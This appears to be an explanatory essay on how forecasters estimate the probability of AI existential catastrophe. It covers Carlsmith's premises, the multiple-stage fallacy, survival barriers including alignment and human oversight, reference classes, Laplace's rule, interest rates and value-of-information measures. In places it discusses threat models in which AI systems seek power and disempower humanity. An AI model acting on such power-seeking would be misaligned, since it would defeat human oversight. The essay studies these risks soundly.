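Soares disagrees with Carlsmith most on premises 3 and 5. On premise 5, Soares argues that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. If so, people would rarely survive a disaster on that scale and be able to treat it as a warning. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this argument and was considering a higher probability for premise 5. If Soares is right, premises 4 and 5 are almost the same premise, and giving each a moderate probability counts the same doubt twice.

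### Does splitting a claim lower the answer?

Soares also objected to the method itself. The classic example of the problem is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

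Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference site, uses this case to explain an error Eliezer Yudkowsky had described. A forecaster may judge the later stages by how the world looks today instead of assuming the earlier stages have already happened. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages had learned a good deal about his chances in the fifth. Even forecasters who know this tend to adjust too little when they have to imagine the earlier successes rather than see them happen.

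A forecaster can also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Finally, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every extra stage tends to lower the final estimate. Yudkowsky advised giving up the method.

Soares's rule of thumb for the last problem is that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give a total of around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came largely from the number of steps.

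Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-premise version. He put the chance that APS systems are feasible at 65%, the chance that alignment is hard at 35% and the chance of catastrophic disempowerment at 20%. The product is 4.6%, so halving the number of steps hardly changed the answer. That is weak evidence, though, because Carlsmith had chosen the figures to be consistent with the longer version.

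The other reviewers provide a slightly better test. Soares reached 77% using three premises and 69% using six. The superforecasters gave 1% directly and 0.2% in six steps, though part of that gap may arise because multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' overall estimates. Both estimates were lower with more steps, as Soares predicted. But his own drop of eight points is small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%, even allowing for his being on guard against the bias. Most of that gap must come from their different beliefs about AI.

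Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go a certain way, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster who refused to split that claim into steps would probably overestimate its probability. Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument in the right places. If one underlying cause would make several steps more likely at once, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. In Trump's case, the first question could have been whether he was a very effective campaigner.

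Jeff Kaufman, whose step-by-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had been one of Yudkowsky's bad examples, defended the method on practical grounds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Businesses often need to know what share of the people who see an offer will buy. They estimate the rate for each step and multiply, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the total. This shows that the multiplication itself is sound. However, a business can measure each step and correct its figures as more customers arrive, while Carlsmith had to imagine worlds that nobody has seen, and Silver went wrong when he tried to do the same.

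As a remedy, Soares suggests also writing a step-by-step argument for survival. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research community is competent and safety-conscious (60%). The chance of all three is 22.5%, which implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These numbers were illustrative, not Soares's own. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

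People make the same objection to his own argument. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only a minimum probability for the outcome, because it could also come about in other ways. On these figures, Carlsmith's premises imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and Soares's example implies at least a 22.5% chance of survival, so the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%. Most of the individuals' estimates in the previous section's table would fall within that range.

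### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from survival in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The authors describe two ways for each to fail, which gives four barriers between humanity and destruction:

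- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The model comes from research on industrial accidents, which compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. With T, C, A and O for the four barriers, the chance of destruction is

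P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 20% chance, the probability rises to 41%, and with 80% it falls to 0.16%. So someone can be fairly optimistic overall without being sure of any particular barrier. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, these figures don't specify a date by which the catastrophe would happen.

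This is arithmetically the same as Carlsmith's argument, though it looks like the reverse. Catastrophe still requires several things to happen together, so moderate guesses about each barrier push its probability down. Carlsmith had himself restated his premises as a list of ways to be safe, with a 95% chance of survival, and Soares replied that this did not remove the bias. The survival version is useful because anyone confident that humanity will be fine has to say which barrier they expect to hold, and others can then question whether it will.

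Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no opinion about any of the barriers, because the barriers depend on each other. People would probably oversee very powerful AI with the help of other AI, which isn't possible if alignment has failed, because the helpers must be aligned too. If this kind of oversight accounted for half of the 50% chance that oversight would work, the chance that oversight fails rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. A similar adjustment for oversight that relies on banning research raises the chance of destruction to 10.4%.

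The size of these adjustments is debatable. Grossi admits that they rely on a disputed principle, which gives equal probability to options when there is no reason to favor one over another. Anyone who had already assumed failed alignment when they chose 50% would also have nothing to subtract. But it is easy to write the correct conditional formula and then fill it with unconditional guesses, and Silver probably made this mistake.

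There may also be barriers that nobody has thought of, and Grossi shows how hard it is to allow for them. Adding one catch-all barrier with a 50% chance of holding halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all stood for four separate barriers, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.4% instead. The forecaster has no evidence for choosing between these figures.

The model can err in the other direction, because an attempt to strengthen one barrier may weaken another. In Grossi's example, a frightening accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research, but someone builds a powerful system anyway. By then the methods of overseeing it are out of date. A list of independent yes-or-no barriers doesn't capture this, because the harm comes from a failed attempt at a ban.

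### When each premise is a range

A forecaster who writes 40% for a premise may mean "somewhere between 10% and 70%". To include this uncertainty, the forecaster can replace each figure with a distribution, draw a random value from each distribution, multiply the values, and repeat many times. This produces a range of overall probabilities, whose mean and median can be far apart.

Suppose an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 60%. Multiplied together, they give 4.7%. Now suppose the forecaster is unsure whether each probability should be 30% or 90%, considers the two equally likely, and treats the six premises as independent. The average for each premise is still 60%, but the possible products now range from 0.07%, when every premise is low, to 53%, when every premise is high. Their mean is still 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product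 of their means. Their median is 2.0%, and the product falls below the mean about two-thirds of the time.

The median falls because a low draw shrinks the product by a larger factor than an equally distant high draw raises it. Compared with 60%, a draw of 30% halves the product, while a draw of 90% raises it by only half. With one draw of each, the product is three-quarters of what it would be if both were 60%.

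The forecaster's credence in the six-premise example is 4.7%, as the simple calculation gave, and using 2.0% to decide how to bet would be a mistake. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two wheels to spin, where one loses 1% of the time and the other 49%. The chance of losing is 25%, the mean of the two, and anyone who used a lower figure would accept bad bets.

The median instead indicates how high the estimate would probably be after the forecaster had settled each premise at 30% or 90%. The estimate would more likely than not end up at 2.0% or lower, with a small chance of ending up above 50%. The single figure of 4.7% doesn't show this range, which might matter to a funder choosing between research projects, because spending money to find out which premises are high could completely change the funder's plans.

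The assumption of independence matters more than the choice between mean and median. If we pick one of the three columns in the earlier table at random, separately for each premise, the 729 possible combinations have a mean of 9.7% and a median of 5.3%. If Carlsmith, the superforecasters and Soares instead each keep their own full set of answers, their totals are 5.1%, 0.2% and 69%, and the mean is 25%.

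Mixing the columns lowers the mean because it often combines Soares's pessimism about alignment with the superforecasters' confidence that people would stay in control. But a person who gives a high answer to one of these questions usually gives high answers to the others. Temperament may not be the only reason, since AI that improved very quickly would make both alignment and control harder. Carlsmith tried a rough version of random sampling and found that it somewhat narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but noted that it missed some correlations of this kind. A simulation with thousands of draws can therefore look more rigorous than a single multiplication while making a worse assumption, that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated.

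### If the argument itself is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens when it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The reader should then put the probability of disaster at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a flaw.

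This makes little difference to moderate estimates but a great deal to extreme ones. Suppose a reader gives any argument about AI a 5% chance of being badly flawed, and would put the risk at 3% without it:

| Probability according to the argument | Reader's probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The first estimate rises sixteenfold. The last falls by only five percentage points, but the chance of survival becomes about fifty times as large. Carlsmith's 5% barely changes, so the possibility of a flaw in the argument is not a good reason to dismiss it as too high. That possibility is a much stronger objection to Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%, if that figure rests on an argument, and to the upper end of Roman Yampolskiy's range. Someone who allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that Yampolskiy's argument was wrong, and even odds of survival if it was,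 would have to put the chance of survival at one in 2,000 or more, whereas Yampolskiy's most pessimistic figure puts it at one in a hundred million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is probably too low for arguments about AI. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error should be higher. Biomedical researchers can also check a result by repeating the experiment, but nobody can yet test whether a superhuman system would seek power.

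A second, independent argument can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. Carlsmith's premises and the four barriers are unlikely to be independent enough, because both assume that the main danger is a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. A mistake about that would undermine both. Carlsmith also had a more general doubt about his own argument. He thought that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult.

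The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the 3% in the last example. It is the probability the reader would give X if the argument turned out to be worthless, so it can't come from the argument. The reader has to estimate it from something else, perhaps the record of earlier technologies and past extinctions.

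## Where does a starting probability come from without a precedent?

An insurer can estimate how likely a new customer is to crash by looking up how often similar drivers crashed in the past. Those drivers are a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to set a starting probability. The customer may be a 19-year-old, a nurse and a resident of Leeds, and each of those groups has a different crash rate, so the insurer has to choose which class to use. Insurers can manage this difficulty, called the reference-class problem, because they have enough records to find out which groupings predict crashes best.

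*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to estimate a probability. Freitas Groff (2023) instead collected every class that seemed relevant and derived a starting probability from each. For human extinction caused by AGI by 2070, the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The class of known threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, gave a risk of about 0.005% over fifty years, while the class of earlier inventions that had seemed threatening gave about 4%.

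### Slow change and displaced species

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned and the sceptics also started from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

The sceptics can point out that people have invented many technologies, some of them terrifying, and none has ended humanity. A reader's comment on the study adds other things that have never existed, such as a technology that killed more than a million people and was cheap and easy to copy, or a supply chain that can run from end to end without human workers. AI might need to break several of these precedents to kill everyone. Someone with no theory of AI can reasonably say that things that have never happened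 are usually hard to bring about.

But this record comes from a world without the kind of AI in dispute. Earlier technologies didn't make plans, and companies are now working to automate the jobs that have always needed people. The world has also sometimes changed quickly. The industrial revolution raised economic growth roughly tenfold, and someone in 1700 who reasoned from the slow growth of earlier centuries would not have predicted it.

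The species comparison is useful because it includes the mechanism that worries people, a more capable competitor taking what others need to live. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and humans didn't have to intend this. But the numbers depend heavily on which species the forecaster counts. In Freitas Groff's collection, the share driven to extinction ranges from zero to 67%. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7%, while the weighted geometric mean, which gives more influence to very low values, is 0.5%.

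The comparison also leaves out people's influence over AI. They can design AI systems, choose what the systems learn and test them before release, although they may do all this badly. Mammoths had no such influence over the humans who hunted them. Natural selection also gave humans a drive to compete for food and territory, and an AI system would have to get such a drive from somewhere else.

Most species survived the rise of humans but lost control of much of the land they lived on, so the species comparison seems to support a fear of losing control better than a fear of extinction. Freitas Groff found a similar pattern across the reference classes, which suggest that AGI will control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans control today. That range isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe, because people might still be directing the AI.

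### Laplace's rule

A formula might seem to offer a way out of this argument. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events whose probability is unknown. It begins by treating every possible value of p, the chance of the event in one trial, as equally likely. Each trial that passes without the event makes the high values of p less plausible. After n such trials, the chance that the next m will also pass without it is

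(n + 1) ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

so the chance of at least one event is

m / (n + m + 1)

Suppose the event is that AI ends humanity, and each year since AI research began in 1956 is a trial. That gives 70 trials without the event and 74 more before 2100, so the risk is 74/145, or 51%. If the trials are instead the 10,000 years or so in which people have had technology of some kind, the risk is 74/10,075, or 0.7%. Other starting dates are just as easy to defend:

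| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 94% |
| Years since AI research began | 70 | 51% |
| Years of human technology | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Years since our species appeared | 300,000 | 0.02% |

These answers can't all be right. The table gives a 51% chance that AI ends humanity but only a 0.7% chance that some technology does, even though AI is itself a technology. The high figures come mostly from the rule's starting assumption. If every value of p is equally likely, the average is 50%, so before any trials the rule gives an even chance that AI will end humanity in its first year. For the first 70 years, it gives 70/71, or almost 99%. Few people in 1956 would have accepted that, and the years since without such a catastrophe have only partly offset the starting assumption.

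Counting inventions instead of years still gives a wide range of estimates. Using a variant of Laplace's rule with a slightly different starting assumption, Freitas Groff estimated a 0.6% to 6.3% chance that the next threatening invention would cause extinction, depending on which past inventions counted as threatening and how finely they were divided.

The rule works well when the trials are alike, as with repeated tosses of the same bent coin. Neither a year of stone tools nor a year of 1970s chess programs is much like a year with superhuman AI. If only years with superhuman AI count, there have been no trials, and the rule can only return its starting assumption. The forecaster has to choose which class of years to count as trials before using the formula, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

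### The burden of proof

If past cases don't settle the starting probability, people tend to argue about who has the burden of proof. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* observes that many people, including its author, implicitly start from a low probability and feel that others need to argue for a higher one. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they are right to do so.

Thorstad's *Epistemics* (2023) applies the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to the claim that humanity faces a very high existential risk. Showing that a catastrophe is physically possible, or that current evidence fails to rule it out, isn't enough to support such a claim. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) gives a reason to start with a low probability. People can invent countless dramatic stories about the long-term future, and most of these stories exclude one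 another. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so nearly all of them must be tiny. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he says he would probably be happy to put below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who gives a favourite scenario 1% "just in case" hasn't shown why it is more likely than the other stories.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if power is useful for almost any goal, as Carlsmith's argument assumes, it doesn't follow that an AI system would pursue power regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people seek permanent control of the world. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much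 that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

The point about rival stories is sound for detailed scenarios but much weaker for broad ones. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet the top card has an even chance of being red. "AI causes an existential catastrophe" covers many stories, and so does "AI never causes one". Counting stories can't show which group deserves more of the probability, so a sceptic who wants to start at one in a million needs a reason for that number too. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad's 2025 essay criticises, replied under the essay that silly scenarios are far less credible than the ones longtermists take seriously.

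One can also answer the bank-robbery example. Humans have broadly similar instincts and grow up supervised by other humans, which may be why so few try to take over the world, though some still do. If companies deploy millions of AI systems, a small minority with extreme aims might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad could fairly reply that this still has to be shown, and that the systems without such aims might stop the others.

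Some of the dispute about the burden of proof comes from confusing belief with action. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* opens with a quotation from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions because the stakes are so great. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before they take a risk seriously.

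The size of a disaster doesn't by itself make it more or less likely, so it shouldn't change anyone's credence. It does change how high that credence has to be before precautions make sense. If a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. If the precaution costs a thousandth of the loss, the threshold is 0.1%. Someone could accept Thorstad's demand for strong evidence, estimate the probability at 0.5% and still want the precaution.

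### What survival so far can show

Sceptics may take some confidence from humanity's survival so far, and for a steady danger they are right to. Asteroids threatened the earliest humans about as much as they threaten people today, so 300,000 years of survival is good evidence that the annual risk of extinction from an asteroid is low.

Superhuman AI is not a steady danger of this kind, because it will either turn out to be deadly or it won't. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote of such hazards that "there is only one 'trial'". People who think superhuman AI would kill everyone and people who think it would be harmless both expected humanity to survive the decades before anyone built it. Under the rules for updating on evidence, surviving those decades therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one view to the other.

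This also gives some reason for hope, because a danger that humanity faces once doesn't add risk every year as asteroids do. The critique notes that humanity survives if superintelligence proves impossible or if people get through its arrival safely, and concludes that the chances of surviving AI in the long run are decent. Extending an annual risk across thousands of years would miss this. But the critique's reasoning doesn't provide the probability of getting through the arrival safely, which is the number in dispute.

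A clean record also calls for caution because people can only look back on a history that humanity survived, however dangerous it was. If a thousand planets had each faced a 90% chance of destruction, the people on the hundred or so that survived would all see an unbroken record.

Smaller catastrophes leave survivors to record them, so their history is more useful. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which implies an annual chance of about 2%. For events that killed at least 10%, the annual chance is about 0.2%, or 14% by 2100. That figure covers all causes, including wars and plagues, and seems to rest on a single event. The forecasting studies require the deaths to occur within five years, and there may be no past event that meets that test. The 14% is still a useful comparison for the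 5% chance that LEAP's experts gave of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100. Their estimate implies that AI alone would add about a third as much risk as the historical rate implies for everything else.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have to make guesses about the future whether or not they answer surveys, and they lose money when they guess badly. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore looked for a forecast in the price of borrowing, first in an online essay and then in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a standard model it is

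r = ρ + σg

where g is the growth rate of the economy and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. The remaining term, ρ, is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich soon, since they will have plenty later, or to kill everyone soon, since nobody will be left to spend the money. Either expectation should raise interest rates, because fewer people will want to lend and more will want to borrow. If ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 1% a year and σ, the strength of their preference for steady consumption over time, is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

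Actual rates were far lower. The US government's 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero as recently as that March. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. They thought the rates showed that investors firmly rejected the idea that it would arrive within ten years.

Rates have risen since, but probably not for this reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the long-run US real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If investors had been raising their expectations of AI, much of the increase should have come around the release of important models. Across the three-day windows around those releases, however, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage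 points. They call the overall rise a puzzle and acknowledge that their short sample or choice of dates could have hidden an effect.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that yields fell, by more than 0.1 points for some bonds. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In the simplest model, a typical release must have lowered either expected growth or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an age of unlimited plenty. The implied fall in that annual chance is about 0.1 percentage points. If it were all extinction risk, it would add up to about 7 percentage points by 2100, more than the whole risk as estimated by the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament.

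Investors more likely accepted lower yields for another reason. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that good news about AI makes the government's finances look healthier and its bonds safer. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save most of what they receive. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with different kinds of investors in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. If that can happen, low rates don't show that investors expect little from AI.

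Extinction is even harder for a market to price. Investors who expect it can bet that interest rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors come to share their fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. This weakens the usual pressure to correct a wrong price. Fear of a disaster with survivors can even lower rates, because people save more to prepare for it.

There is almost no direct evidence that interest rates respond to the risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues looked for some and found only a few studies of related questions. During the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. These results suggest that people plan around their own chances of survival, but they aren't evidence that bond traders take the risk of human extinction into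 account.

Even a market that priced extinction perfectly would say little about most of the forecasts in dispute. If a bond is worthless after extinction, and extinction has a probability q over the bond's life of T years, the risk raises the annual yield by roughly

−ln(1 − q) / T

Evan Hubinger's figure of above 10% within a decade would add at least one percentage point to the yield on a ten-year bond, which might be noticeable. The 25% by 2100 that the concerned group gave at the start of their study would add 0.4 points to the yield on a bond maturing in 2100, even if all of that probability were for extinction. The AI specialists' 3% would add 0.04 points, a third of the gap between the highest and lowest of Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates.

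## How far should a piece of evidence move an estimate?

Someone who has settled on a starting probability still has to decide how much to change it when something happens. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the answer. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that something will happen by the probability that it won't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After new evidence,

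new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a certain kind of AI accident has a 50% chance of happening by 2030 if AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 5% chance if it won't. If the accident happens by then, the Bayes factor is 10.

Now suppose two people hear about the accident and agree on that factor. One starts at 20% and the other at 0.12%, the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded for the concerned and the sceptics at the end of their study. The concerned person's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.0012 to 0.012, a probability of about 1.2%. Other factors work the same way:

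| Bayes factor | Starting from 20% | Starting from 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 96% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% |

After the accident, one person thinks catastrophe is likely and the other still thinks it very unlikely, yet neither has made a mistake. Both multiplied their odds by the same number, so the concerned person's odds are still about 208 times the sceptic's, although the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 to 70 percentage points. The sceptic's estimate has risen tenfold, so the sceptic has not ignored the evidence, though it might look that way to an onlooker.

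To reach 10%, the sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 92. Evidence that strong is hard to find, because even if it were certain to appear in a world heading for catastrophe, it could have at most about a 1.1% chance of appearing in a world that wasn't.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can together have the same effect. Two accidents with a factor of 10 each would raise the sceptic's estimate to 11%, but only if, given the first accident, the second was still ten times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. If the same faulty software caused both, the second accident adds little evidence.

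People can also overrate evidence by asking only how well it fits their hypothesis. Suppose hundreds of scientists sign a letter warning about AI. If such a letter would have a 90% chance of appearing in a world headed for catastrophe and a 60% chance in a safe world, the Bayes factor is only 1.5, and an estimate of 20% should rise to 27%. For real events, people mostly argue about the chance of seeing the evidence in a safe world, since nobody can observe many safe worlds and measure it.

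### Why expected updates cancel out

Anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried already. Forecasters use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. Take a person at 20% who sees a 30% chance that the answer to some crux will be yes, and who would then move to 40%. The two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average back to 20%:

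0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × x = 20%

This gives x ≈ 11%. Someone who planned to move to 40% after a yes but stay at 20% after a no would have an average future estimate of 26%, so their estimate today should already be 26%.

A yes adds 20 percentage points and a no subtracts about nine, but a no is more than twice as likely, so this person will probably become slightly less worried. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a disaster has to lower it a little if the deadline passes without one.

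The rule covers a person's expectations about their own estimate, so they can still expect other people's estimates to change. A sceptic can reasonably predict that concerned people will lower their estimates as uneventful years pass, while concerned people can predict that events will lead the sceptic to raise theirs.

It also limits how likely a sceptic can consider a large update. If a question has probability q of resolving yes and the current estimate is p, the estimate after a yes can't be higher than p/q. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%. If a sceptic would move to 10% after an AI system killed a thousand people, and thinks there's a 5% chance of that happening, their estimate should already be at least 0.5%.

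### Value of information

A Bayes factor alone doesn't show which questions are worth asking, because the answer that would change someone's estimate a lot may be very unlikely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposed measuring how informative a question is, as well as how accurate the forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with what it calls the value of information (VOI).

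McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new estimate x from an old estimate p is

KL(x‖p) = x log₂(x/p) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − p))

If the crux has a probability q of resolving yes, and the estimate would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, then

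VOI = q × KL(p₁‖p) + (1 − q) × KL(p₀‖p)

This is how much the forecaster expects to gain from the answer, measured with a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also the expected fall in the forecaster's uncertainty, as Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, explain. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

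which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

An entropy of 0.07 bits means little to most people, so the institute divides each question's VOI by H(p), the most that any question could be worth. H(p) is the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, since the answer would remove all the uncertainty.

For the person at 20% in the last example, the oracle is worth 0.722 bits. A yes would raise the person's uncertainty to 0.971 bits, because 40% is closer to an even chance than 20% is. A no would lower it to 0.513 bits. The average, weighted by the 30% chance of a yes and the 70% chance of a no, is 0.650 bits. The VOI is the difference between 0.722 and 0.650, about 0.072 bits, or about 10% of the oracle's value.

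That would be a very good crux. Rosenberg and colleagues report that at least half the people in each of their groups had at least one question worth at least 5–10% of the oracle. For example, they describe a sceptic at 1% with a crux that has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, and a no would lower it to about 0.4%.

Measuring a question against an oracle also lets us compare sceptics with everyone else. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million is already almost certain, so even the oracle could tell them little, and every question would look nearly worthless to them if measured only in bits.

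Even a terrible event may not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the forecasts behind the study of the concerned and the sceptics, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of an AI catastrophe was 3% and would have stayed at 3% if this happened, so for her the question's value of information (VOI) was zero. She thought the attacks, however harmful, had no bearing on whether humanity would survive.

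VOI is limited as a guide to decisions because it measures changes in belief whether or not they would affect what anyone does. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%, the person at 20% should take it whether the crux moves their estimate to 40% or to 11%. For the sceptic at 1%, a less informative question could determine whether to take the precaution.

### Value of discrimination

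Two people who disagree may want to know which questions would bring them closer together. The institute's measure for this is the value of discrimination, or VOD, which is the expected narrowing of their disagreement. It starts from how much each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates a and b, the disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

VOD is the pair's current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer to the crux. A negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more. Calculating the expected disagreement requires a single probability that the answer is yes, so the institute uses the geometric mean of the pair's odds as a compromise.

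Suppose the concerned person in the earlier example meets a sceptic with these views:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Chance of a yes | 30% | 20% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 40% | 0.4% | 39.6 |
| Estimate after a no | 11.4% | 0.05% | 11.4 |

The odds of a yes are 0.43 for one and 0.25 for the other. Their geometric mean is 0.33, or a probability of about 25%. Weighting the two outcomes by this probability gives an expected gap of 18.3 percentage points. The institute's formula, which uses D instead of percentage points, also gives a reduction of about 8%. This is a little more than the roughly 5% reduction that Rosenberg and colleagues expected from one of the best questions in the 2023 study.

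A yes would double the gap in this example. The pair expect to converge only because a no is more likely, and a no would narrow the gap mostly by making the concerned person less worried.

A question can have a positive VOD only if the two people disagree about how likely a yes is. If both gave a yes the same probability, each one's average future estimate would equal their present one, so the expected gap between their estimates would be at least as wide as it is now. The same is true when D measures the disagreement. A question on which they share a forecast may still be very informative for each of them, but they shouldn't expect the answer to narrow their disagreement.

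### Asking experts for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, to find high-value questions. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely and usually due by 2030, that would raise this probability a lot, and gave the new probability. They repeated this for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070. The answers formed a "conditional tree", a branching diagram of events with a probability on each branch. The researchers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the best questions.

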